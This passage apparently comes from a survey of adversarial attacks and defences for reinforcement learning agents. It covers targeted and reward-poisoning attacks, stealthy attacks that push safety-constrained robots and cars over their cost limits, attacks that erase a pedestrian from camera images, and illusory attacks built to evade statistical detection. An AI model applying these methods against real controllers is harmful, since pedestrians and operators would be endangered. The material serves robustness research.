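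Return also doesn't measure harm that the reward leaves out. The reward for Aliengo and ANYmal depends on forward speed and joint effort, with no term for falling. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted falls separately in their 2025 tests. Under STAR, ANYmal's fall rate rose about thirtyfold, from 0.025% to 0.746% of control steps, while its reward dropped by less than half.

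## Wrong as what the attacker wants or a safety rule forbids

A task reward can leave out the harm that an attacker intends or an operator fears, so some researchers judge actions by a separate standard. This standard can be a state, goal or behaviour that the attacker chooses, in which case the attack succeeds if the agent brings it about. It can also be a safety rule that the agent must obey however much reward it gives up.

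### A state chosen by the attacker

An attacker can choose a target for an agent, just as in a targeted attack on a classifier. Suppose a thief waiting in the warehouse's right-hand passage wants the cart to come through it. The attack succeeds if the cart goes right at the obstacle, even though Q* rates right as highly as left. It fails if the cart goes straight, even though that wrecks the cart. Judging the attack doesn't require knowing the correct action, because the attacker has chosen the target.

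The attacker still has to turn a distant goal into a target for each step. The enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues aims to bring the agent into a chosen state after H steps:

1. A video prediction model predicts what the screen will show after a given sequence of actions.
2. A planner samples 2,000 action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final screens are closest to the target. It then samples new sequences that resemble those, and repeats this for several rounds.
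3. The attacker applies Carlini and Wagner's method to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence.
4. The game moves on one step, and the attacker plans again from the new state, so one failed perturbation need not ruin the attack.

To avoid picking targets by hand, Lin and colleagues let the agent play up to some point, took H random actions, and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the game to the point before the random actions and attacked. They counted the attack as a success if the final screen was within a fixed distance of the target screen. The success rate was above 70% in three of the five Atari games for targets up to about 40 steps away. It was lower in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the model's predictions were less accurate.

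Random play reached these target states, so many of them were probably harmless. The success rate measures how well an attacker can steer the agent, not how much damage the steering does. The distance between screens is also a crude measure. In Pong, a screen where the paddle has just hit the ball differs by only a few pixels from one where it has just missed.

### Long-term goals and chosen behaviours

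An attacker may care about what the agent does over a long period instead of where it is at one moment. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (Tretschk, Oh and Fritz, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle that should take goods from a seaport to a sorting centre but delivers them to the attacker's property. The paper expresses such a goal as a second reward, defined by the attacker. A network is trained to maximize this reward by adding a small perturbation to each observation, while the victim's weights stay fixed. The attacker's decision problem is the same as when minimizing the victim's return, except that the reward is different.

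In Tretschk and colleagues' Pong experiment, the attacker earned a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. Eight victims trained only to win scored about 100 such points in 40,000 frames without an attack. Under attack, they scored about as many as agents trained for the attacker's goal from the start. The researchers also tried a simpler attack that used the fast gradient sign method to induce the action one of those agents would take. Against three victims that OpenAI had released, this attack induced the desired action only 49% to 61% of the time, and the attacker's total was much lower.

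The victim's own values are of little help with such goals. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that querying a policy shows which action suits its own task, but not which one suits an arbitrary goal of the attacker. They trained an attacker that changes the victim's actions directly. In one navigation task, the victim reached the attacker's goal 11.1 times per episode and its own 0.8 times. With a car that was harder to steer, the figures were 5.5 and 4.7, so the attack often succeeded by the attacker's standard even though the car reached its own goal almost as often.

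The attacker can also specify an action for every state. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the attacker alters the rewards during training, and a deterministic target policy defines the "target action" in each state. The attack succeeds to the extent that the agent's actions match the target actions. This gives every state a label, as in image classification, but the attacker chooses the labels.

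Writing down a whole target policy is difficult, however. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RAT*, learn one from preferences instead. They describe a robot that collects coins near a bomb. An attacker who minimizes its reward leads it away from the coins, whereas an attacker who wants to destroy it has to lead it into the bomb. In their method, a judge sees two short recordings, σ⁰ and σ¹, and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. A network r̂ learns to give higher rewards to the preferred recordings, using the model

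P(σ⁰ preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over σ⁰) / [ exp(Σ r̂ over σ⁰) + exp(Σ r̂ over σ¹) ]

Reinforcement learning on r̂ then produces an "intention policy", which acts as the attacker wants the victim to act. The attacker trains its perturbations to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's action distribution under attack and the intention policy's. Another network gives more weight to the states that matter most. The maximal action difference attack instead maximizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's action distribution under attack and its usual one.

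Bai and colleagues tested RAT on simulated robot arms. An attack succeeded if the arm left the object within 5 cm of a position the attacker had chosen. The table gives success rates in percent. Zhang and colleagues introduced the learned adversary in 2021. Here it was trained either on the same kind of learned reward as RAT or on the attacker's true reward.

| Task | Learned adversary, learned reward | Learned adversary, true reward | RAT |
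|---|---|---|---|
| Door lock | 39.5 | 76.5 | 87.0 |
| Window close | 23.5 | 99.0 | 72.5 |
| Drawer close | 4.0 | 57.5 | 76.0 |
| Faucet close | 4.5 | 66.5 | 91.0 |

The director and actor, which did well at minimizing rewards, succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts on each of these tasks. Having a target action for each state seems to matter a great deal. When Bai and colleagues removed the intention policy, RAT's success rate on another task, opening a drawer, fell from 99% to 22%. But the labels came from a script that always gave the correct preference, so the success rates do not measure how well RAT copes with inconsistent human judges.

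All these scores measure only whether the attacker got what it asked for. If the thief's cart injures someone on the way to the right-hand passage, the attack scores the same as if nobody had been hurt. A victim that resists the thief may still be vulnerable to a vandal, whose target is the shelf straight ahead.

### Separate rewards and costs

Engineers who want to rule out certain harms whatever the attacker's aim can write a safety rule. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP. It is an MDP with a second signal, a cost c(s, a, s′) of zero or more for breaking the rule, and a threshold κ (the Greek letter kappa) for the total cost. Let V_r(π) be the expected discounted sum of rewards under the policy π, and V_c(π) the expected discounted sum of costs. The task is then to

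maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, judge an attack ν on such a policy by two numbers:

effectiveness = V_c(π under ν) − V_c(π)

stealthiness = V_r(π under ν) − V_r(π)

They call an attack effective if the first number is above zero and stealthy if the second is at least zero. An operator can easily monitor speed or progress towards a goal and may notice a drop, but a collision sensor gives no signal until the collision. The definition of effectiveness is weak, though, because an attack can raise the cost a little and still leave it below κ.

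Suppose a walkway for people crosses the warehouse. A run that cuts across it earns a reward of 12 instead of 10 but has a cost of 1, and the operator allows an average cost of 0.1 per run. Within this limit, the cart does best by cutting across in one run out of ten, at random, for an average reward of 10.2. An attacker then shows the cart an image that makes it always cut across. The average cost rises from 0.1 to 1, so the attack has an effectiveness of 0.9, and the average reward rises from 10.2 to 12, so it has a stealthiness of 1.8.

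### Why raising the reward can make a policy unsafe

Liu and colleagues call a policy tempting if it earns more reward than the best policy that keeps its cost within κ. Always cutting across the walkway is tempting. Every tempting policy must break the constraint, because no policy that keeps its cost within κ can earn more than the best one that does.

If an attacker raises the reward of an optimal safe policy, the policy's cost must exceed the limit κ. This is the reasoning behind the maximum-reward attack, which searches for observations that maximize the victim's reward. The argument holds only if the victim is already optimal, because a suboptimal victim may earn more under attack when the perturbation corrects one of its mistakes.

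The maximum-cost attack raises the cost directly. Where tempting policies exist, an optimal safe policy is vulnerable to this attack because its cost is already at the limit κ, like that of the cart that crosses the walkway in exactly one run out of ten, so any increase breaks the constraint. If its cost were below κ, the agent could earn more by following a tempting policy in a small share of episodes and still stay within the limit. This assumes that the agent may choose at random, at the start of an episode, which policy to follow.

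For a deterministic victim, the attacks choose these observations in practice:

maximum reward: ν(s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of Q_r(s, π(ŝ))

maximum cost: ν(s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of Q_c(s, π(ŝ))

Q_r and Q_c are critics for the victim's future reward and future cost. As one-step attacks, both may miss the true maximum.

Liu and colleagues also derive a limit on the cost that one perturbed step can add:

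added cost ≤ 2·L·ε · [ p·C + γ·C/(1−γ) ]

L is a limit on how fast the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, C is the largest possible cost of a step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state from the current one. They conclude that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states, which makes p small. The advice is sensible, but the formula gives it little support. With γ = 0.99, the second term in the brackets is 99·C and the first is at most C, so keeping away from unsafe states lowers the formula's limit by at most 1%.

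### Experiments with speed limits and boundaries

Liu and colleagues attacked simulated robots' policies that were trained with PPO-Lagrangian, an algorithm that subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast and incurs cost when it exceeds a speed limit or leaves a corridor. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that lies partly outside the permitted area. Each entry in the table gives the average reward and then the average cost per episode.

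| Task | No attack | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 625 / 184 | 625 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 340 / 79 | 359 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 693 / 66 | 714 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 248 / 39 | 296 / 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 153 / 24 | 122 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 186 / 67 | 232 / 81 |

Both attacks were effective in all six tasks. The maximum-reward attack was also stealthy in four of them. In the other two, the reward fell enough that an operator would have noticed, by a third in Car-Circle and by more than 80% in Drone-Circle.

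Surprisingly, the maximum-reward attack caused clearly more cost than the maximum-cost attack in three tasks. This is likely because the cost critic had too little data, since the victim hardly ever breaks the rule but collects reward at almost every step.

The maximal action difference attack lowered the reward but mostly failed to raise the cost, and in Car-Circle it did worse than random noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that earns less reward may also avoid risky regions. For example, a robot that can barely run does not exceed a speed limit. Anyone who judged attacks only by lost reward would therefore choose the wrong one here.

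Training under the maximum-cost attack made Car-Run policies much safer. Their cost stayed near zero under both attacks, while their reward without an attack fell from 561 to 506. In Car-Circle, the same training cut the reward from 447 to 270.

### Attacks from recordings of safe driving

These attacks need the victim's network and critics. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, assume that the attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a similar environment to practise in. The attacker does not know the safety rule either, and has to infer it:

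1. The attacker trains a policy of its own in the practice environment and records the states it visits.
2. A network learns to give a score of −1 to states from the safe recordings and +1 to states from the attacker's policy. The attacker then retrains its policy to avoid high scores, and repeats both steps once.
3. Another network learns from the recordings to predict the next observation from the current one and the action.
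4. During the attack, the attacker searches for a perturbation that would lead its own policy into a high-scoring next state, and shows the perturbed observation to the victim.

A bad state is thus one that the safe expert does not visit. This may include harmless states that the expert had no reason to enter, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that telling two policies apart is not the same as identifying violations.

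The attack still worked well. Across five simulated tasks with three perturbation sizes each, it caused a higher cost than random perturbations in 12 of the 15 conditions. In seven, it also beat both the maximum-cost and the maximum-reward attack, which had access to the victim's critics. At the largest perturbation size, the average cost on Car-Run rose from 0.1 to 257. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7. On Drone-Run, the cost rose from 0 to 256, but the reward fell from 1,137 to 964, so that attack was not stealthy by Liu and colleagues' definition.

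Fan and colleagues checked that the inferred rule contributed to this by shuffling the labels of the expert's and learner's states before training the score. With access to the victim's gradients, the attack produced an average cost on Car-Circle of 101 with the real score and 53 with shuffled labels, compared with 39 for random noise. Recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well as recordings of the victim, so keeping the victim's data secret offers little protection.

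They also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track by altering the encoded camera image and speed readings that its policy receives. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 attacked segments and in none of the 20 segments without an attack. An attack that used the victim's own cost critic drove it off in only 3 of 10. The critic's cost estimate barely changed within the permitted perturbations, and following its gradient mainly made the robot slow down.

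A safety margin helped in simulation. Car-Run policies trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned less reward (721 to 794 instead of 853), but they incurred no cost under the two smaller perturbation sizes. This fits the argument that a policy already at its cost limit is easy to push over it.

### When other agents can prevent the harm

With several agents, whether an action breaks a rule can depend on what the others do next. If one cart enters a crossing when it should have given way to another, they collide only if the other cart fails to brake. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) study teams whose members share a reward but each have their own cost and threshold. The attacker alters the observations of a few randomly chosen members.

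Their MinMax attack first chooses target actions for those members. It looks for the joint action a_M with the highest value after the other members have made the small changes v to their usual actions a_U that reduce this value most:

a_M = argmax over a_M of min over v of Q(s, a_M, a_U + v)

It then searches for perturbations that bring each affected member's action as close as possible to its target. One version uses a critic for the team's cost, and the other a critic for the team's reward.

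Zhu and colleagues compared these with random noise, the maximal action difference attack, and the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, on teams trained with four algorithms. In one task, six agents control robot hands that have to turn an object. When three agents in a team trained with MAPPO-Lag were attacked, the cost version of MinMax raised the cost from 0 to 21.4, while the ordinary maximum-cost attack raised it to 18.6. The reward under MinMax was 627, slightly above the 619 without an attack.

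The advantage over the older attack is modest, since the standard deviations of the two costs are 9.6 and 9.3. For a team trained with MACPO, random noise was almost as harmful as MinMax, with costs of 128.8 and 129.8, but the noise also lowered the reward, which would have made it easier to notice. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that safe teams are vulnerable than that an attacker must anticipate the other agents' responses.

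### Omitted harms and unavoidable violations

A safety constraint covers only the behavior its designer specified. In Fan and colleagues' MetaDrive tests, the cost is the number of steps the car spends above 10 km/h. Collisions and leaving the road end the episode but add no cost. An attack that crashes the car immediately would therefore score as less harmful than one that makes it drive slightly too fast for a minute.

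Adding up costs over an episode also gives short episodes lower totals. In Drone-Circle, Fan and colleagues found that larger perturbations raised the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%. Beyond a certain perturbation size, the total cost fell even though the drone was flying worse. For the wheeled robot, they avoided this by counting every step that remained after it left the track as a violation.

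A violation may also have been unavoidable. If the cart is about to crash whatever it does, and a crash has a cost of 1, every action incurs that cost. For a single action, we should therefore ask how much of the cost was avoidable:

avoidable cost = Q_c*(s, a) − min over b of Q_c*(s, b)

Q_c* is an action's expected cost if the agent afterwards avoids further cost as well as possible. When the crash is already unavoidable, the difference is zero for all three actions, and the earlier action that made it unavoidable counts as the wrong one. The effectiveness measure instead compares whole episodes with and without the attack, so a crash that would have happened anyway adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out.

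Even an avoidable cost doesn't necessarily violate the constraint, because the threshold applies to an average. The constraint allows the cart to cross the walkway in one run out of ten, so a single crossing doesn't show a violation. The constraint forbids particular actions only when κ = 0. It then rules out any action that has a chance of incurring an avoidable cost in a state the agent could reach at no cost. Such rules are also natural candidates for a formal proof that a forbidden action never occurs.

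### When reward and rule disagree

A reward-based verdict accepts the actions with the highest reward value in the true state. A strict rule accepts those with the lowest expected cost. The two verdicts conflict on any action that passes one test and fails the other. At the start of a run, the cart has these choices:

| Choice | Reward | Cost | Highest reward? | Lowest cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
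| Cut across the walkway | 12 | 1 | yes | no |
| Take the marked route | 10 | 0 | no | yes |
| Stay parked | 0 | 0 | no | yes |
| Drive into a shelf | 0 | 1 | no | no |

Driving into the shelf is the only action that gets the same verdict under the reward and the safety rule. Under the rule alone, a cart that never moves does nothing wrong, and the walkway is the best route if only the reward counts. If the fastest route also obeyed the safety rule, no policy would be tempting, and an agent trained only on the reward could learn to be safe.

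Liu and colleagues object to merging the two signals into one reward, r − λ·c, with a weight λ (lambda) for safety, because the weight is hard to choose and the merged number is hard to interpret. The merged reward can also hide the harm an attack does, as the walkway example shows. With λ below 2, the cart should always cut across, and with λ above 2 it never should. Cutting across in one run out of ten is optimal only if λ is exactly 2, when both routes are worth 10. An attack that then sends the cart across the walkway in every run causes no loss in the merged reward, although it multiplies the cost by ten.

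## When the false observation would justify the action

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* introduces its SHIFT attack with the example of a car approaching a crosswalk with a pedestrian on it. The attacker removes the pedestrian from the camera image, so the car drives on. Driving on is disastrous in the true state, but it is reasonable given the image, because a useful car can't brake at every empty crosswalk.

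The two verdicts come from different standards. By the true-state standard, an action is right if it has the highest Q* in the state the environment is really in. By the evidence standard, it is right if it has the highest expected value given everything the agent could know:

Σ over s of b(s) · Q*(s, a)

Here b(s) is the probability that the agent should assign to the state s, given its past observations and actions, the rules of the environment, and the chance that someone is tampering with the camera. (Using Q* is a simplification, because it assumes that the agent will know the true state from the next step on.)

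Suppose the warehouse cart receives an image of open floor, and the probability that the image hides an obstacle is p. Going straight is worth 10·(1−p), and going left is worth 9.9·(1−p) + 10·p, so left is better when p exceeds 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. A cart that drives straight into a hidden obstacle acted correctly on the evidence if p is below that threshold and made a mistake if p is above it, even though the image is the same in both cases.

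### Whether the policy is at fault

The argument for clearing the car's policy runs as follows:

1. The policy can act only on what it observes.
2. It observed an empty crosswalk.
3. At an empty crosswalk, driving on is the right action.
4. So the policy chose correctly, and the fault lies with the camera.

The first premise is true, but a policy's observations can include earlier images. If the pedestrian was visible half a second ago, a policy with a memory has evidence that an image of a suddenly empty crosswalk may be false. A designer who gives the policy only the latest image removes that evidence.

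The second premise holds when an attack removes a pedestrian from the image, but not for most of the attacks in earlier sections. When an attack changes each pixel by 0.001, the pedestrian is still clearly visible, and the policy chooses the wrong action even though the image contains all the evidence required to choose the right one. The false ball in Pong is an intermediate case, since the real ball was still on the screen.

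The third premise is about actual crosswalks, but the policy has only an image of one. Whether the image justifies driving on depends on how often such images are false and how much harm a mistake would do, as with the cart. Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion is only that the policy is not at fault. The car still hits the pedestrian, and an engineer still has to fix something, perhaps by adding a second sensor.

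Under the evidence standard, a policy is at fault only if another policy with the same information would have done better. In a small enough task, one can work out whether such a policy exists.

### A task without a best policy

In the three-state task of Zhang and colleagues, the agent can stay or move on. Moving on leads from state 1 to state 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1. (The transitions printed in the paper contradict its rewards; the ones given here are those that fit its values.) The agent earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states in place of the true one.

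Without an attacker, the best policy moves on in state 1 and stays in the other two. It earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The attacker ruins it by showing state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, so that the agent always does the opposite of what it should. The same trick works on every deterministic policy that stays on one observation and moves on at another. That leaves the policies that ignore their observations:

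| Policy under attack | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Choose at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |

In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy is best in every state. Zhang and colleagues use their example to prove that this can fail under attack. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the random one in all three states, so the agent may need a stochastic policy. But no stochastic policy is best in every state either. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must always stay, whatever it sees, and that policy earns nothing from state 1, where choosing at random would earn 50.

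Zhang and colleagues left open whether a policy with memory could be best in every state. Kaplowitz and colleagues used the same example to prove that such a policy need not exist. If the attacker always shows the same image, an agent trying to get 100 from state 2 must stay for as long as it sees that image. But if the agent starts in state 1, it sees the same sequence and so stays there forever too. This assumes that the agent does not see its rewards while it acts.

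A best policy does exist once the probability of each starting state is fixed. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that the policies with the highest guaranteed return are then exactly those that belong to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose the three starting states are equally likely and the attacker's images reveal nothing about the state. The states then remain equally likely whatever the agent does. Staying earns a reward in two of them and moving on in only one, so the best policy always stays and has an expected value of 66.7. In an episode that begins in state 1, all of this policy's actions are wrong by the true-state standard, but none is wrong by the evidence standard.

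Memory still often helps the agent. Kaplowitz and colleagues solved a shortened version of Freeway, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. On the default settings, a fixed sequence of moves was optimal and false images could do no harm, so they started the agent at random from one of two similar-looking screens. The game was then worth 0.857 to the agent without an attacker, 0.817 when both sides used memory, and about 0.759 when neither did. In a four-state game they designed, however, memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0 because the attacker could adapt its false observations to the agent's first action.

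### Observations with the same best actions

The attacker in the three-state task can always replace the true state with one that calls for the opposite action. Li and colleagues argue that small perturbations rarely allow this. They define the intrinsic neighbourhood of a state as the permitted observations that have the same optimal action set:

B*(s) = { s′ in B(s) : argmax over a of Q*(s′, a) = argmax over a of Q*(s, a) }

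If the attacker may show only members of B*(s), the ordinary optimal policy is also the best policy under attack. It takes an action that is optimal for the observation and therefore also optimal in the true state. As shown earlier, an agent in a discounted task loses nothing as long as all its actions are optimal, so the policy's value under attack is V*, which no policy can exceed even without an attacker. In the three-state task, the restricted attacker could only swap states 2 and 3, and staying is optimal in both.

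The 2024 version of this theory, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, assumed that every permitted observation shares the optimal actions of the true state. In 2025, Li and colleagues instead restricted the attacker and argued that the restriction makes little difference. They prove that, for perturbations of size ε, every state that violates the 2024 assumption lies within ε of a tie between optimal actions or of a jump in Q*. They conclude that these states have a volume of about ε^d, where d is the state's number of dimensions, which is practically zero for images.

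This estimate is right only if ties occur at isolated points, but they usually form boundaries. Suppose a state consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the optimal action changes where the first number passes 0.5. The states within 0.01 of that boundary make up 2% of the space, however large d is. With d = 4, ε^d would give a millionth of a percent. Volume is also a poor guide to risk because an attacker can wait until the agent comes near a boundary.

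A better reason to think that most exceptions are harmless is that the best two actions differ very little in value near an ordinary boundary. The dangerous exceptions are observations where the values change abruptly, as when a pedestrian disappears.

### High returns and robustness in training

Training for high returns does not produce robust agents, even if the ordinary optimal policy is also robust. One reason, given in an earlier section, is that a network whose value estimates are accurate on average can still have errors near almost every state. Li and colleagues also show that, in the task they constructed to demonstrate this, only a narrow band of states is vulnerable when the error is small at every state.

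*On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports a second reason. It compares policies trained normally with policies trained against the strongest attacker. The table gives average returns, with the lowest result from six kinds of attack.

| Robot | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, worst attack | Trained against attacker, no attack | Trained against attacker, worst attack |
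|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 |
| Walker | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 |

Both kinds of training improve the policy in small steps and stop where no small change helps. According to the paper, training against the strongest attacker creates many additional stopping points, where the policy is stable but earns little reward. This can happen even when the attacker cannot change the optimal action. In a task with two states and two actions, training against the attacker can stop at a robust policy that beats the worst possible policy by less than half as much as the ordinarily trained policy does. The paper proposes BARPO, which adjusts the attacker's strength during training and consistently did better than training against the strongest attacker.

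The robot results do not show that poor optimization is the only cause. The proof that optimal policies are robust applies to a finite set of actions, but these robots have continuous controls. The best force at a joint changes slightly with the robot's position, so two neighbouring states rarely have exactly the same optimal action. The intrinsic neighbourhood may therefore contain little more than the true state.

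### One action for several possible states

Even for a finite list of actions, requiring the true and observed states to have the same set of optimal actions is stricter than necessary. Suppose left and right are both optimal at the obstacle, and the attacker shows the agent a position nearer the left wall, where only left is optimal. The sets differ, but the observation is harmless because the agent goes left, which is also optimal in the true state. If instead only left is optimal in the true state but both are optimal in the observed one, an agent that picks right makes a mistake. It could prevent this by always breaking ties in favour of left.

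A policy without memory can lose nothing only if each observation has a single action that is optimal in every state that could have produced it. Such an action may not exist even when every pair of these states shares an optimal action. For example, if the sets of optimal actions in three possible states are {left, straight}, {straight, right} and {left, right}, every pair has an action in common, but no action is optimal in all three.

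Often there is no such action. An image of open floor may come from open floor, where only straight is optimal, or from the obstacle, where only left and right are. But going left costs just 0.1 in one case and nothing in the other. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, choose actions by this kind of comparison. For an observation o, their agent takes

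π(o) = argmax over a of min over s in B(o) of Q(s, a)

where B(o) contains the states that o could have come from. For the cart, the worst case is 9.9 for left and right and 0 for straight, so it goes round an obstacle that it cannot see.

By this rule, the right action is the one with the best worst-case outcome, even if it is not optimal in any of the possible states. Suppose a child is about to run into the road from either the left or the right. Swerving away from the child is best in each case, but swerving the wrong way is fatal. If the driver does not know which side the child is on, the right action is to brake hard, which loses some time but avoids the risk of swerving into the child.

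The rule needs no estimate of how likely an attack is, but it can't rank actions if one of the possible states is hopeless. If the cart's image could also come from the state in which a crash is unavoidable, every action has a worst case of 0, and the rule no longer prefers left to straight. Comparing each action with the best one in each state would avoid this, since going left is never more than 0.1 worse, while going straight can be 10 worse. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) also starts from beliefs about the true state, and trains policies to keep an error defined on those beliefs low while earning a high expected return.

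An agent with a memory can shorten the list of possible states. Sun and Zheng do this as follows:

1. Begin with all states that the first observation could have come from.
2. After each action, replace them with all states that could follow.
3. Remove those in which the attacker could not have shown the new observation.

In the crosswalk example, a pedestrian in the middle of the road cannot disappear by the next frame, so every state on the list still contains the pedestrian, and the car brakes. Such lists are too large to compute for screen images, so Sun and Zheng train a diffusion model on clean screens and use it to generate several cleaned-up versions of each observation.

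On a grid with gold and a bomb, their agent earned 176 under attack. It earned 46 when it tracked the possible states but did not use the worst-case rule, and −71 when it used the rule without tracking. In Pong, with changes of up to 15/255 per pixel, the full method scored 19.3, while cleaning alone scored 18.8 and the worst-case rule alone scored −21, so cleaning accounted for nearly all of the full method's performance.

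Sun and Zheng's agent uses worst-case reasoning both when it learns its values and when it acts. Venkatesh and colleagues separated the two with PB-GT, which collects data under attack using the worst-case rule but learns ordinary values. They tested each set of learned values with both ways of acting on a five-by-five grid, where each step gives a reward of −1, the gold gives 10, and the attacker can report a neighbouring cell. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's lowest result across 21 trained attackers and the case without an attack.

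| Learned values | Way of acting | No attack | Attackers trained against this way of acting | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | highest value | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | best worst case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Pessimistic | highest value | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| PB-GT | highest value | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| PB-GT | best worst case | −732 | −611 | −848 |

Most of the protection in the last column comes from how the agent chooses its actions. With pessimistic values, changing only that improved the worst case in 448 of the 500 runs. But the pessimistic agent did very badly without an attacker, wandering until the 1,000-step limit in 70% of episodes. It still considered between three and four cells possible on average, and on such a small grid some of them were often next to the bomb. In 268 of the 500 runs, its worst result came when nobody was attacking it.

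The pessimistic agent gave up far less reward on a continuous version of the grid with smaller perturbations. There it earned 3.67 without an attack and 1.98 under a matched attack, compared with 4.08 and −20.75 for the ordinary agent. Based on the averages for each grid, the attacker would have to be present in about 80% of episodes on the small grid before the pessimistic agent earns more on average, but in only 2% on the continuous one.

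### Images that show a different situation

These defences assume that the true state is among those the agent considers. That assumption fails if the agent allows only for small changes to each pixel and the attacker removes a pedestrian from the image. Venkatesh and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their model.

SHIFT is one of them. The paper counts a state as valid if some policy can reach it, and an observation as realistic if it lies close to a valid state. It then defines three further properties:

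- An observation is semantics-changing if a valid state nearest to it differs from the true state.
- It is history-aligned if a nearest valid state could have followed from what the agent recently observed.
- Recent observations are trajectory-faithful if their total distance from the true states is small.

A change of meaning in this sense does not always change the best action. An image where the pedestrian's coat is blue instead of red, or a parked car is a metre further back, may match a different valid state, but the car should still brake. The intrinsic neighbourhood is defined by the optimal actions, so it would include such images if they were permitted. History alignment is also a weak requirement, because even an extremely unlikely sequence of events satisfies it.

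SHIFT's search for harmful images does take the action into account. The attacker knows the victim's policy, its defences and the true state, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a diffusion model on clean play to generate the next image from the last few images and actions. The model starts from noise and removes it in many small steps.
2. During the attack, push the image at each of these steps in the direction that lowers Q-pi(s, π(image)), the value in the true state of the action that the image induces.
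3. Correct the image with a second network, trained only on clean images, so that it stays realistic.

One version, SHIFT-O, starts from the true history and deletes the pedestrian from the current image, so a careful agent could notice that the pedestrian vanished. The other, SHIFT-I, continues the history that the victim has been shown, and can present an imaginary drive in which the car has already passed the crosswalk. Its images fit together much better than SHIFT-O's, but a single true image would reveal that they were false. The paper describes this as a trilemma, in which existing attacks achieve at most two of the three properties well.

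The next table gives average scores when the attacker interferes at every step. Without an attack, an ordinary DQN scores 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator AirSim.

| Victim | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Penalty on action changes (Zhang and colleagues) | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
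| Small value errors everywhere (Li and colleagues) | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Cleaned images and worst-case rule (Sun and Zheng) | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| True state reconstructed from history (DMBP) | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Sun and Zheng observed that a Freeway agent scores about 21 by always moving forward, whatever it sees. Most of the defended agents in the table would therefore have done about as well or better by ignoring the screen, like the agent that ignores its observations in the three-state task.

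Pixel changes of up to 15/255 left Sun and Zheng's agent with a score of about 29 in the same game. Rotating the image by one degree changed 27% of its actions and left it with a score of 27.2. SHIFT-O lowered the score more, although it changed only 23% of actions.

### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

An agent might still detect false images from their frequencies, for example because empty crosswalks have become suspiciously common. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, designed attacks that avoid this. Let ρ be the probability distribution over everything the victim observes and does in an episode without an attack, and ρ_ν the same distribution under the attack ν. The attacker's problem is to

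minimize the victim's expected return subject to KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) ≤ ε

where ε now limits how detectable the attack is, not how much each image changes. If the divergence is zero, no statistical test on the victim's observations and actions can do better than guessing. Franzmeyer and colleagues name this a perfect illusory attack.

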